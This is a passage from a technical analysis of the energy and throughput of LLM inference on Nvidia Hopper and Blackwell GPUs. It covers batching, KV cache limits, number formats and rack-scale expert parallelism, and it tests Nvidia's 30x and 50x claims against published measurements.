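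With a single short request, the H200 takes 14.6 milliseconds per token to read the weights but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It generates 69 tokens per second and, assuming it runs at rated power, uses 10.2 joules per token. On the same assumption, the B200 takes 8.75 milliseconds and uses 8.75 joules per token. Its faster arithmetic makes no difference here because reading the weights takes nearly all the time. It has 1.67 times the H200's bandwidth and 1.43 times its rated power, so it generates 1.17 times as many tokens per joule.

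A second request adds almost no time, because both requests use the same weights. Ignoring the KV cache, computation takes as long as reading the weights at a batch size of W × C / (2 × P × M), which is 206 for the H200 and 281 for the B200. Up to that size, energy per token falls in inverse proportion to the batch size, and no user waits longer. Above it, each step takes longer as the batch grows, and energy per token stays constant. By the same arithmetic, a prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough to make prefill compute-bound.

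The table gives joules per token at rated power, without the KV cache. FP4 weights take 4.5 bits each.

| Batch size | H200, FP8 | B200, FP8 | B200, FP4 | B200 gain, FP8 | B200 gain, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 1.2x | 2.1x |
| 32 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 1.2x | 2.1x |
| 256 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 1.4x | 2.6x |
| 512 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 1.6x | 3.2x |

FP4 roughly doubles the B200's gain over the H200 at every batch size. But at batch size 1, an H200 with 4-bit weights would use 5.7 joules per token, and the B200's gain would shrink back to 1.2x. The B200 would keep its full gain only at large batch sizes.

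One can also add up the energy of individual operations, as *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does for the A100. It puts the energy of fetching a byte from HBM at 105 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that of a 16-bit matrix operation at 0.70, so fetching a byte takes as much energy as 150 operations. A 16-bit weight has two bytes and takes part in two operations per request, so the arithmetic uses less energy than fetching the weight until about 150 requests share the fetch. The A100 becomes compute-bound at almost the same batch size, about 153.

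Memory reads and arithmetic can overlap in time, but their energies always add up. Karfakis and colleagues found A100 runs that took within 10% of the same time but differed by up to 6.6x in energy per GPU. Their model, which counts the work of each component, predicted measured energy with average errors of 3% to 7%.

### When the KV cache takes over

Unlike the weights, a KV cache normally serves only one request. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, stores keys and values for 8 heads of 128 numbers in each of its 80 layers. That makes 163,840 numbers for every token of context, or 164 kilobytes at 8 bits each. A request with 8,000 tokens of context adds 1.3 gigabytes of memory traffic to every step. The median AgentX request, with 142,000 tokens, would add 23 gigabytes, a third the size of the weights.

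At batch size 32, the caches account for 7% of the bytes read with 1,000 tokens of context per request, and 37% with 8,000. At about 13,400 tokens, the chip reads as much cache as weights.

A larger batch shares each read of the weights among more requests, but each request also has its own cache that must be read. If reading that cache takes longer than the arithmetic for one token, decode remains memory-bound at any batch size. For this model, that happens above about 2,100 tokens of context on the H200 and 1,500 on the B200. The B200's 1.6x gain from faster arithmetic is therefore available only for short conversations.

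Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, found that batching saves less energy per token when prompts are longer. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on an H200 and generated 512 tokens per request. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 16 cut the energy per token by 11.2x with 512-token prompts, but by only 3.7x with 4,096-token prompts. The formula gives about 14x and 9x. The measured reductions are smaller partly because they include prefill, and batching reduces prefill energy only slightly for long prompts.

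### Memory capacity as a separate limit

The caches also have to fit in memory. The 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 leaves 71 gigabytes free on an H200 and 110 on a B200. The next table shows the largest batch that fits at each context length and the resulting joules per token at rated power. These batch sizes leave no memory for anything else, so real batches would be somewhat smaller.

| Context per request | Largest batch, H200 | Largest batch, B200 | J/token, H200 | J/token, B200 | B200 gain |
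|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 433 | 671 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 1.5x |
| 8,000 tokens | 54 | 83 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 1.4x |
| 32,000 tokens | 13 | 20 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.4x |
| 128,000 tokens | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 1.5x |

At 8,000 tokens, both chips are memory-bound. The B200's 1.4x gain combines a factor of only 1.17 from higher bandwidth per watt with a factor of 1.2 from its larger batch. FP4 weights would free another 31 gigabytes on the B200 and raise the batch to 107. If the cache stays at 8 bits, FP4 weights would improve the B200's tokens per joule by only 1.3x at this length, compared with 1.8x at batch size 1.

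When memory is full, each step reads nearly all of it once and takes about the same time at any context length. Doubling the context halves the number of requests that fit, and so halves the tokens per joule. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this *The 1/W Law*, where W is the context window. Using a power model based on H100 measurements, they estimate that the B200's advantage over the H100 for Llama 3.1 70B is 1.75x with contexts of 4,000 tokens and 1.49x with 64,000. The advantage shrinks because fewer requests share the B200's higher baseline power. Chen and colleagues seem to divide the output of eight GPUs by the power of one, which would inflate their absolute figures but not these ratios. The B200 results are projections with an uncertainty of about 20%.

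The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, so comparing the two separates the effect of memory from that of arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the H200 as an upgrade aimed at decode. With the 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, a single 80-gigabyte H100 has room for only 7 requests of 8,000 tokens and would use 2.4 joules per token, six times as much as an H200. A sensible operator would instead spread the model over two H100s, which together have room for 68 requests and would use 0.49 joules per token, ignoring communication. This reduces the H200's advantage to 1.3x, so much of the sixfold gain would come from configuring the H100 badly.

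*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One H100 could run a batch of at most 64. Two H100s reached 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68% below that of the single GPU. One B200 could run a batch of 3,072, so adding a second saved no energy.

A larger memory can yield more tokens per joule even if it uses more energy to move each bit. Karfakis and colleagues simulated an A100-class chip with either 40 gigabytes of HBM or 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used on graphics cards, at equal bandwidth. GDDR7 uses 1.4 times as much energy per bit as HBM. Above 20 tokens per second per user, batches were small and the HBM version produced 12% to 15% more tokens per joule. At lower speeds, the GDDR7 version produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule, because more requests fitted in its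 memory.

The same simulator shows why operators have to retune their software after an upgrade. For a DeepSeek-V3 installation of 144 GPUs, doubling either bandwidth or peak compute saved no more than 6% of the energy per token if the operator kept the old settings. With new settings, the savings rose to 26% for bandwidth and 31% for compute. Doubling compute saved more because it allowed larger batches at the required response speed. Extra capacity helped little because the installation already had enough.

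For agents, memory capacity also determines how much history stays in HBM between steps. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on eight B200s and on eight B300s in AgentX. The B300 has about 50% more memory, and the weights take up the same space on both, so the B300s have room for about twice as much cache (43 million tokens instead of 22 million).

The B300s had a cache hit rate of 91% in HBM with 384 sessions running at once, while the B200s reached 73% with only 196. The B200s found nearly another 20% in the host computer's slower memory, so they reloaded most of the missing history instead of recomputing it. Capacity is probably not the only reason for the difference in hit rate, because both machines had room for about 112,000 tokens per session. Quilici and colleagues did not report energy for these runs, but larger batches and fewer reloads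 should both raise tokens per joule.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculations so far use a chip's rated power and full memory speed, but a chip usually reaches neither during decode. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), GPUs draw 80% to 90% of their rated power in prefill but only 40% to 60% in decode. Power also rises with the number of active requests. In the measurements that Chen and colleagues use, an H100 draws 300 watts when it serves one request and 600 watts when it serves 128. The larger batch therefore reduces energy per token by only about half the factor that the formula gives.

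These two errors can cancel out. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip specialised for decode, includes a profile of Llama 70B in FP8 on four H100s with a batch size of 32. During decode, the GPUs used 34% of their rated power and 32% of their peak bandwidth. If they read only the necessary data, each step took about three times as long as the formula gives but used about a third of the rated power, so the energy per token was within about 6% of the formula's value. This is a single configuration, and the two percentages need not match in others.

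Chips also lose time between pieces of work. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested models with about 4 billion parameters on an H200, with the host computer launching each small GPU program separately. At 1,000 output tokens, the shortest length they tested, the GPU was idle more than half the time. It drew 147 to 292 watts in memory-bound decode, so capping its power at 280 watts instead of 700 changed throughput by less than 3%.

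Slowing the arithmetic units also made little difference. When Ma and colleagues cut the clock from 1,980 to 780 megahertz, throughput fell by about 1% or less in nearly all configurations with 1,000 output tokens. In those runs, faster arithmetic would have barely raised throughput. But with large batches and very long outputs, power approached the full 700 watts, and the 280-watt cap cut throughput by up to 44%.

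Rated power can also distort comparisons between memory types. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the H200 with a version of the H100 that has about half its bandwidth, using a program that does little except stream data through memory. Both chips are rated at 700 watts, so dividing bandwidth by rated power gives the H200 about twice the bytes per joule. But the H100 needed about 350 watts to reach its full bandwidth, and the H200 needed at least 550. If both reached a similar share of their peak bandwidth, the real gain was at most 1.3x.

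The share of rated power used in decode also varies between makers. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports 50% to 60% for Nvidia's A100 and H100, and 80% for AMD's MI300. A comparison based on rated power would therefore make the Nvidia chips look less efficient relative to AMD's than one based on measured power.

The formula treats a group of GPUs as one large chip and leaves out the time and energy used for communication between them. Chung and colleagues found that, at a fixed batch size, adding GPUs raised the energy per token in every case on B200s and in 93% of cases on H100s. More GPUs saved energy only if they made room for a larger batch.

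### How well measurements agree

Chung and colleagues in the University of Michigan's ML.ENERGY group made the broadest comparison of the H100 and B200. They tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations, using vLLM, a common program for serving language models. For each language model, they waited until the batch was full, then divided the GPUs' energy use by the number of tokens generated. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared an H100 with an H200 NVL, an air-cooled version with a 600-watt limit. Like Ma and colleagues, they used the energy counter built into Nvidia's GPUs, which excludes the rest of the server.

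*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines readings from the GPUs, CPUs and main memory with measurements of the whole server. In tests on servers with four H100s each, the GPUs typically accounted for over 60% of the energy.

The table compares these results with the formula. Each number is a gain in tokens per joule, and a value below 1 means a loss.

| Change | Formula | Measured | Source |
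|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200, same latency limit | 1.6–1.7x | 1.5x (median) | Chung and colleagues |
| H100 to H200 NVL, dense models up to 8 billion parameters | 1.0–1.7x | 1.2–1.6x | Vellaisamy and colleagues |
| Batch size 1 to 32, models of about 4 billion parameters | about 25x | over 20x | Ma and colleagues |
| Batch size 32 to 256, 70 billion parameters | about 8x | about 1.3x | Niu and colleagues |
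| 16-bit to FP8, batch size 8–16 | up to 2x | 0.8x (median) | Chung and colleagues |
| 16-bit to FP8, batch size 65–256 | up to 2x | 1.1x (median) | Chung and colleagues |

The formula predicts the change from one chip to another well. The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. Results ranged from 53% more energy to 82% less. The largest saving was for Qwen 3 235B, a model so large that memory capacity probably limited the H100s. The B200 tended to use more energy than the H100 when the latency limit was tight. For one smaller Qwen model, two H100s could run a batch of 128 within the limit, while a single B200 could run only 64.

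The match for the H200 NVL is partly coincidence. Those tests generated only 10 tokens per request, so much of the energy went into prefill and fixed overheads. The two computers also had different processors. The gain was smallest at the highest load, where the H200's extra bandwidth helps least.

The clearest failure is FP8, which used more energy than the 16-bit format in all seven comparisons at small batch sizes, by 13% to 56%, even though halving the number of bytes should help most there. Converting values between formats takes extra operations, and a small batch has too little other work to make up for them. Niu and colleagues found a saving of about 30% for Llama 3 405B, whose weights are much larger. A buyer who expects a narrower format to double the tokens per joule should first measure tokens per joule at the intended batch size.

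The much smaller effect of batching in *TokenPowerBench* is harder to explain. Its figures include prefill and the rest of the server, and the energy per token of both falls less than proportionally as the batch grows, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole difference between 8x and 1.3x. Model size also had a weaker effect than expected. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the energy per token by 7.3x, which is far less than proportional, although Niu and colleagues call it "super-linear". Small models probably spend much of their energy on overheads that do not depend on the number of parameters.

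The formula's absolute values are usually too low, especially for small models. At batch size 1 on the H200 NVL, it gives 0.3 joules per token for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, but Vellaisamy and colleagues measured 2.2 and 4.9. For Qwen 3 32B on a B200, Chung and colleagues measured 0.21 joules per token at batch size 128 and 0.15 at 512, while reading the weights and doing the arithmetic should alone take about 0.06 and 0.03. Cache reads, prefill for new requests and waiting time all add to the measured figures.

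The measurements agree, at least in direction, with what the formula predicts for long contexts. Qwen 3 32B's answers to science problems were 11 times as long as its chat answers, and at most 128 fitted in a batch instead of 512. The energy per token doubled, so each answer used 23 times as much energy. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), whose methods Chung and colleagues followed, warns that energy per token does not account for such differences in length.

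Vellaisamy and colleagues saw an even steeper rise within a single kind of request. On the H200 NVL, Llama 3.1 8B used 0.55 joules per token for outputs of 128 tokens and 2.36 joules for outputs of 8,192, or 4.3 times as much. The growing cache should have added only about 50%. Their standard setup did not use optimised attention code, so it may have moved the cache several times per step.

Mixture-of-experts models fit the formula less well. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 activates only 3 billion parameters per token, about a tenth as many as the dense 32-billion version, but Chung and colleagues found that it used only 3.56 times less energy per token. One reason is that requests in a large batch need different experts, so the chip has to read most of the weights anyway.

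For ordinary chip upgrades, bandwidth and arithmetic per rated watt give a fair first estimate. With 2.8 times the bandwidth of the GB300's chips and 1.64 times the rated power, Rubin should gain 1.7x per watt in memory-bound decode, or 2.2x if it runs at 1,800 watts and keeps its full bandwidth. These estimates are close to the nearly 2x per megawatt that Ibarra and colleagues found at moderate response speeds. A gain of 30x would require the two systems to run very different batch sizes or to differ in something the formula leaves out.

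## Linking 72 chips into one machine

A model as large as DeepSeek-R1 has to run on several accelerators, which exchange data at every layer. Hopper GPUs do this in groups of eight over NVLink, Nvidia's fast network, while a GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs in the same way. The larger network has raised throughput per GPU by up to 4.4x or hardly at all, depending on the response speed. It also helps explain the 30x gain Nvidia projected in March 2024 for GPUs with only five times the peak arithmetic speed of their predecessors.

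### Spreading the experts

DeepSeek-R1 has 58 layers that contain experts, which are separate sets of weight matrices. In each of these layers, a small router sends every token to 8 of 256 experts, as Nvidia describes, and one more expert processes all tokens. Under expert parallelism, each GPU stores a few whole experts, and the tokens travel to them. One layer works as follows:

1. Each GPU runs attention for its own requests, using its own copy of the attention weights.
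2. The router picks eight experts for each token.
3. Every GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. Engineers call this an all-to-all exchange.
4. Each GPU runs its experts on all the tokens that have arrived.
5. A second all-to-all exchange returns the results to the GPUs where the tokens started.

An operator with 64 GPUs can run eight copies of the model on eight GPUs each, or spread one copy over all 64. Patel and colleagues call the second arrangement wide expert parallelism. The table compares the two for DeepSeek-R1 in FP8, assuming each GPU also keeps its own copy of the roughly 30 billion parameters outside the experts.

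| | Eight copies, 8 GPUs each | One copy on 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per GPU in each layer | 32 | 4 |
| Expert weights per GPU | 80 GB | 10 GB |
| Memory left for the KV cache on an H200 | about 31 GB | about 101 GB |
| Average tokens per expert and step, with 64 requests per GPU | 16 | 128 |

Both 16 and 128 tokens are below the point at which a B200 becomes compute-bound, so the additional tokens add little processing time. The wide arrangement also frees memory for more requests, which makes the batches even larger.

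The total gain is much smaller than eightfold because every GPU must still read its own attention weights and the KV caches of its own requests. Nvidia's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* reports up to 1.8 times the throughput per GPU on a GB200 NVL72 when 32 GPUs share the experts instead of 8, at 100 tokens per second per user. Smaller models with fewer experts gain less, since exchanging data between GPUs can take more time than the wider layout saves.

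### The cost of the exchange

DeepSeek-R1 represents each token as 7,168 numbers. The model sends these numbers to eight experts in an 8-bit format and gets back eight sets of 16-bit results. This moves 172 kilobytes per layer, or about 10 megabytes per generated token. With 128 requests per GPU, each GPU must send about 1.3 gigabytes at every step.

In a GB200 NVL72, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second from each GPU, so the exchange takes at least 1.4 milliseconds. The InfiniBand network that typically connected H100 servers carries 50 gigabytes per second per GPU and would need 26 milliseconds. To generate 50 tokens per second for each user, a whole step can take only 20 milliseconds. The actual slowdown is smaller because software can overlap part of the exchange with other work, and some tokens are already in the same server as their experts. Newer InfiniBand links are twice as fast,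 but still only one-ninth as fast as NVLink.

An operator with a slower network can accept slower responses, use fewer GPUs per copy of the model, or shrink the batch. Slower responses waste little hardware if users can wait, but using fewer GPUs or a smaller batch reduces the number of tokens per weight read. A rack-scale network therefore helps most at intermediate response speeds, where batches are still large but each step has to finish quickly.

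At very high speeds the advantage fades again. A batch of four tokens can reach at most 32 of the 256 experts in a layer, so some GPUs sit idle while others are busy. In tests on a single B200 server, Patel and colleagues found that tensor parallelism worked better than expert parallelism for batches of up to 16 requests. Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into slices, so all GPUs share the work for every token equally. The GPUs must then combine their partial results up to twice per layer, but eight GPUs in one server can do that over NVLink without a rack. Batches this small also need little bandwidth. At high speeds, B300 servers connected by InfiniBand performed as well as a GB300 NVL72.

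The B200 and the GB200 have nearly the same GPU, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the network. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues measured slightly less than three times the throughput per GPU on the GB200 NVL72 as on the B200 at 60 tokens per second per user, and almost no advantage at 130. Three months later, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reported a GB200 advantage of up to 4.4x at 125 tokens per second per user. Both machines ran in FP4 with separate GPUs for prefill and decode.

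The hardware did not change between February and May, so the increase from almost nothing to 4.4x must have come from software and perhaps from different request lengths. The earlier software didn't reach the upper limit set by the network. Since the GB200's GPU is rated for 20% more power than the B200, 4.4x per GPU is about 3.7x per rated watt.

### Prefill and decode on separate chips

When prefill and decode share GPUs, a long new prompt can delay the next token for everyone already receiving a reply. Placing the two stages on separate GPUs prevents this and lets the operator choose a different layout for each stage. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Patel and colleagues describe high-throughput configurations with as many as four prefill groups for one decode group. For fast responses, one prefill group feeds three or four decode groups, each with a small batch.

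The KV cache then has to move from the prefill GPUs to the decode GPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that the cache is roughly 500 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1, which takes 10 milliseconds to transfer at 50 gigabytes per second. This transfer happens once per request, whereas the experts exchange data at every layer of every step, so ordinary networks are practical for separating the two stages.

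Hopper can use both techniques if users accept slower output. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from the group behind the serving program SGLang, describes a test on 96 H100s in 12 servers. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, the system generated 22,300 tokens per second per server, or about 2,800 per GPU. Comparisons that limit Hopper to a single server, with both stages sharing its GPUs, overstate Blackwell's advantage because part of the gain is also available on Hopper.

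### Inside the 30x claim

In March 2024, Nvidia compared one GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs, with nine eight-GPU H100 servers connected by InfiniBand. The model had 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 large experts. Each request had 32,768 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. Replies had to start within 5 seconds and continue at one token every 50 milliseconds. Nvidia projected a 30x gain in throughput per GPU, with the GB200 in FP4 and the H100 in FP8. On its product page, it also projects a 25x gain in energy efficiency under the same conditions.

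The 50-millisecond limit was particularly difficult for the H100 to meet. In FP8, the model's weights take up about 1,831 gigabytes, so they need at least three H100 servers. The natural layout gives each server a third of the layers and passes tokens from one server to the next, so little data crosses the slow network. But the servers then read their weights in turn, and the eight H100s in each server together read about 27 terabytes per second. If the batch is large enough to use every expert, reading all the weights takes 67 milliseconds, which limits each user to at most 15 tokens per second.

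To reach 20, the H100s had to either split individual layers across servers, which puts far more traffic on InfiniBand, or use batches small enough to leave some experts unread. With 4-bit weights, which the H100 can store and convert, the same reads would take about 38 milliseconds and stay within the limit. The choice of FP8 for Hopper therefore mattered beyond its effect on arithmetic.

Patel and Nishball examined the claim within a month, using their own simulator. They describe the baseline as an H200, although Nvidia's footnote names the H100. The mismatch in formats was the largest factor they found, and removing it reduced the gain from 30x to about 18x.

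They also objected to the long prompts. Having to prefill 32,768 tokens within 5 seconds effectively ruled out large batches on Hopper. With 512 input tokens, 2,000 output tokens and the same response-time limits, the simulated gain was less than 8x.

Nvidia made matters worse by splitting every layer on Hopper 64 ways with tensor parallelism, which Patel and Nishball call the worst possible scheme for the H200. In their simulation, extending tensor parallelism beyond one server cut throughput per GPU by about 23% while raising user speed from 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second. Nvidia's own *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* supports their objection, reporting that a mixed layout on 64 GPUs produced three times the throughput of 64-way tensor parallelism at the same user speed. The post repeats the 30x figure with a mixed layout, but doesn't show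 how well the H100 would do with its own best layout.

These results let us roughly divide the 30x, assuming that the 8x simulation used the same formats, as the order of Patel and Nishball's argument suggests.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 on the GB200, FP8 on Hopper | 1.7x | gain falls from 30x to 18x |
| Long prompts with a 5-second limit | at least 2.3x | gain falls from 18x to under 8x |
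| Faster GPU in the same format | 1.7x to 2.5x | memory bandwidth over the H200, FP8 arithmetic |
| Network, layout and the 50-millisecond limit | at most 3x to 5x | remainder |

The size of each factor depends on which ones are removed first, because slow links reduce performance more when the time limits are tight. But it is hard to find a plausible order in which the chip's own speed contributes more than about 2.5x when both chips use the same format. Patel and Nishball accepted that, apart from the unequal formats, an operator could achieve the scenario, but called it "not exactly a scenario that is representative of the market".

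Nvidia later reported another 30x gain for the GB200 NVL72, on the industry benchmark MLPerf Inference v5.0. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Blackwell platform sets new performance benchmark in MLPerf Inference v5.0* explains that this result compares a 72-GPU rack with a server of eight H200s, both running Llama 3.1 405B. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, so the gain per GPU is a little over 3x. That is far below the 2024 projection. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it has no experts to spread across GPUs.

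### What the tests found

The earliest public measurements of the rack were of maximum throughput. In June 2025, the first part of LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 2.7 times the H100's decode throughput per GPU. By September, LMSYS had reached 4.8 times the H100's throughput in decode and 3.8 times in prefill, with the experts in FP4. Decode throughput in that configuration was 13,386 tokens per second per GPU. With the experts in FP8 and attention in 16 bits, it was 9,087, or about 3.3 times the H100's, so the lower precision increased decode throughput by a factor of about 1.5.

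vLLM, the project behind another serving program, reports 10,100 decode tokens per second per GPU on the GB200, compared with 2,200 on the H200 in its earlier work. That is 4.6x, although the two setups may have differed in other ways. Decode ran on only eight GB200s, so the width of the rack can explain little of this gain. At maximum throughput, with well-tuned Hopper systems as the baseline, Blackwell seems to produce four to five times as many tokens per GPU. Going by chip power ratings, the 4.8x LMSYS result is 2.8x per watt.

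*InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) compared the machines across a range of response speeds. The tests used random text so that no system could reuse a KV cache. For DeepSeek-R1 at 30 tokens per second per user, the GB200 NVL72 produced about eight times as many tokens per provisioned megawatt as an H200 server.

The H200 ran as a single server in FP8, while the GB200 ran in FP4 and used wide expert parallelism and separate prefill. Chen, Patel and Nishball acknowledged the difference and planned to test these techniques on eight-GPU servers too. Nvidia's 15x lower cost per token comes from the same benchmark, so it doesn't isolate the hardware's effect either.

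Nvidia's 4x figure from October 2025 is for a different kind of machine and model. Nvidia reports that the B200 delivers over 10,000 tokens per second per GPU on Llama 3.3 70B at 50 tokens per second per user, four times the H200's throughput. This dense model needs no expert parallelism and fits easily within one server. The 4x and 15x figures differ partly because one measures throughput and the other cost, but mostly because the model behind the 15x figure can use the whole rack and Llama 3.3 70B doesn't need it.

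In February 2026, Patel and colleagues compared Blackwell with a much stronger Hopper baseline. Their H100s used separate prefill, wide expert parallelism and multi-token prediction, in which the model proposes several tokens at once and then checks them together. Blackwell's lead still grew, reaching 55x per GPU for the GB200 NVL72 at 75 tokens per second per user and 100x for the GB300 NVL72 at 116, because faster software for Blackwell more than offset the better baseline.

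| Comparison | Model | Speed (tokens/s per user) | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 vs H100, decode | DeepSeek-V3/R1 | maximum throughput | 4.8x per GPU | LMSYS |
| B200 vs H200 | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 4x per GPU | Nvidia |
| B200 vs H100 | gpt-oss 120B | about 90 | 3x per megawatt | Chen, Patel and Nishball |
| B200 vs H100 | gpt-oss 120B | about 180 | 7x per megawatt | Chen, Patel and Nishball |
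| GB200 NVL72 vs H200 server | DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 8x per megawatt | Chen, Patel and Nishball |
| Blackwell NVL72 vs H100 | DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 9.7x per dollar | Patel and colleagues |
| GB200 NVL72 vs H100 | DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | up to 55x per GPU | Patel and colleagues |
| GB300 NVL72 vs H100 | DeepSeek-R1 | 116 | up to 100x per GPU | Patel and colleagues |
| Blackwell NVL72 vs H100 | DeepSeek-R1 | 116 | up to 65x per dollar | Patel and colleagues |

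The 100x figure again compares FP4 on Blackwell with FP8 on Hopper. With FP8 on both, the largest gain was 65x, so the format contributed about 1.5x, as in the LMSYS tests. The GB300's GPU has about 2.5 times the H100's FP8 arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Neither the format nor the speed of the individual chip can explain the remaining factor of about 26.

Much of this factor comes from the choice of speed. At 116 tokens per second per user, the gain was 100x per GPU but 65x per dollar, so a Blackwell GPU must have cost about 1.5 times as much per hour as an H100. At 40 tokens per second, the gain was 9.7x per dollar, or roughly 15x per GPU at the same price ratio. Nearly tripling the required speed therefore made the gain per GPU about seven times as large, probably because the H100s were near their maximum speed and had very little throughput left.

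### Two meanings of 50x

Nvidia first used "50x" for Blackwell Ultra in 2025, before the GB300 had shipped. It projected that a GB300 NVL72 would give each user ten times as many tokens per second as Hopper, and produce five times as many tokens per second per megawatt. Nvidia multiplied the two to get a 50x increase in what it called "AI factory output". According to Nvidia's product page, the projection was for DeepSeek-R1 with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. It assumed that the GB300 ran in FP4 with prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and that the H100 ran in FP8 with both stages on the same GPUs.

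In February 2026, Nvidia used the same number for throughput per megawatt alone, with both machines serving users at the same speed.

In an invented example, a one-megawatt Hopper site produces 1 million tokens per second when each user receives 10 per second, but only 100,000 when each user receives 100. A GB300 site of the same size produces 5 million when each user receives 100. That is 50 times the Hopper site's output at the same speed per user, but only 5 times its output at 10 tokens per second per user.

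| Comparison | Gain in user speed | Gain in throughput | Provisioned energy per token | "50x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper at 10 tokens/s, GB300 at 100 | 10x | 5x | 1 J to 0.2 J | 10 × 5 |
| Both at 100 tokens/s | none | 50x | 10 J to 0.2 J | 50 × 1 |

Moving to this GB300 operating point would save 80% of the energy per token for an operator whose users were content with Hopper's slower output, and 98% for one who already had to deliver 100 tokens per second. The 2025 figure counts faster service as part of the gain, which users may value, so it isn't a measure of energy efficiency. Some press coverage has confused the two. TechBriefly, reporting on the February benchmark, gave 50x as the gain in throughput per megawatt and then explained it as the product of 10x and 5x.

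The 100x from InferenceX v2 is a gain per GPU, and the corresponding gain per megawatt is smaller.

### Whether the 2024 claim held

Patel and colleagues concluded that Nvidia had promised too little in 2024, and their data support this for DeepSeek-R1 at 75 tokens per second per user and above. The gain per GPU exceeded 30x even against H100s with wide expert parallelism and separate prefill, which answers much of the earlier criticism about Hopper's layout. At 116 tokens per second, it exceeded 30x even without FP4.

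However, Nvidia projected the 30x gain at 20 tokens per second per user. On DeepSeek-R1, the gain had already fallen to about 15x at 40 tokens per second per user, and it was below 5x at maximum throughput. The 30x projection would therefore almost certainly not hold for this model at the speed Nvidia named.

The claim has a reasonable defence. Patel and Nishball identify Nvidia's test model as GPT-4, which has 55 billion attention parameters and 111 billion in each expert. If each token uses two experts, 277 billion parameters are active, 7.5 times as many as in DeepSeek-R1. Serving such a model at 20 tokens per second may strain a Hopper system as much as serving DeepSeek-R1 at a much higher speed. The model is not public, so outsiders cannot check this by running it.

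The claim therefore held for a large mixture-of-experts model at speeds demanding for Hopper. It did not hold for dense models, where the measured gains were about 3x to 4x per GPU, or for bulk work at maximum throughput. For gpt-oss 120B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model that fits in one server, the gains were 3x to 7x per megawatt. These exceptions matter less than they did in 2024 because, according to Nvidia's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models*, all ten of the highest-ranked open models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were mixture-of-experts models. An operator's gain can still be 5x or 50x, depending on the required speed.

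### When eight GPUs beat the rack

Even a large mixture-of-experts model may run more cheaply on eight-GPU servers than on a 72-GPU rack. MiniMax M3 has 432 billion parameters, about two-thirds as many as DeepSeek-R1. When SemiAnalysis ran it on recorded coding sessions in August 2026, eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers produced more tokens per dollar than the GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes the difference mainly to software.

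A rack needs a router, a program that sends each request to the GPUs that already hold its history. Nvidia's router, part of a package called Dynamo, has more work to do as the histories in use grow in number and length, so it can become the bottleneck with long agent sessions. Nvidia also had no well-tuned code for spreading this model's experts over many GPUs. Without that code, the extra links bring little benefit, but the owner still pays for them. In the May comparison on DeepSeek-R1, the GB200's gain was 4.4x in throughput but 3.87x in cost, which implies that each GPU in the rack cost about 14% more per hour than a B200.

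The model's size also matters. At 4.5 bits per parameter, its weights would fill about 243 gigabytes, and two B300s together have 576 gigabytes of memory. Quilici and colleagues report that the best configuration overall used tensor parallelism across two B300s. None of the best configurations used expert parallelism for decode, probably because too few requests ran at once to keep all the experts busy.

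Quilici and colleagues spread both the experts and the requests over four GB200 GPUs. With 40 sessions, throughput was 0.60 times that of plain tensor parallelism, and the slowest tenth of replies took more than three times as long to start. Each GPU held the histories of only some sessions, so a 300,000-token session had to start its prefill again if it was sent to a GPU without its history. With 32 sessions, the cache hit rate was 28.8%, although 96.0% was theoretically possible.

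SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to improve the rack's results on MiniMax M3, and the jump in its DeepSeek-R1 results between February and May suggests the gains could be large. But MiniMax M3 fits on two GPUs, so it won't need 72 even with better software.

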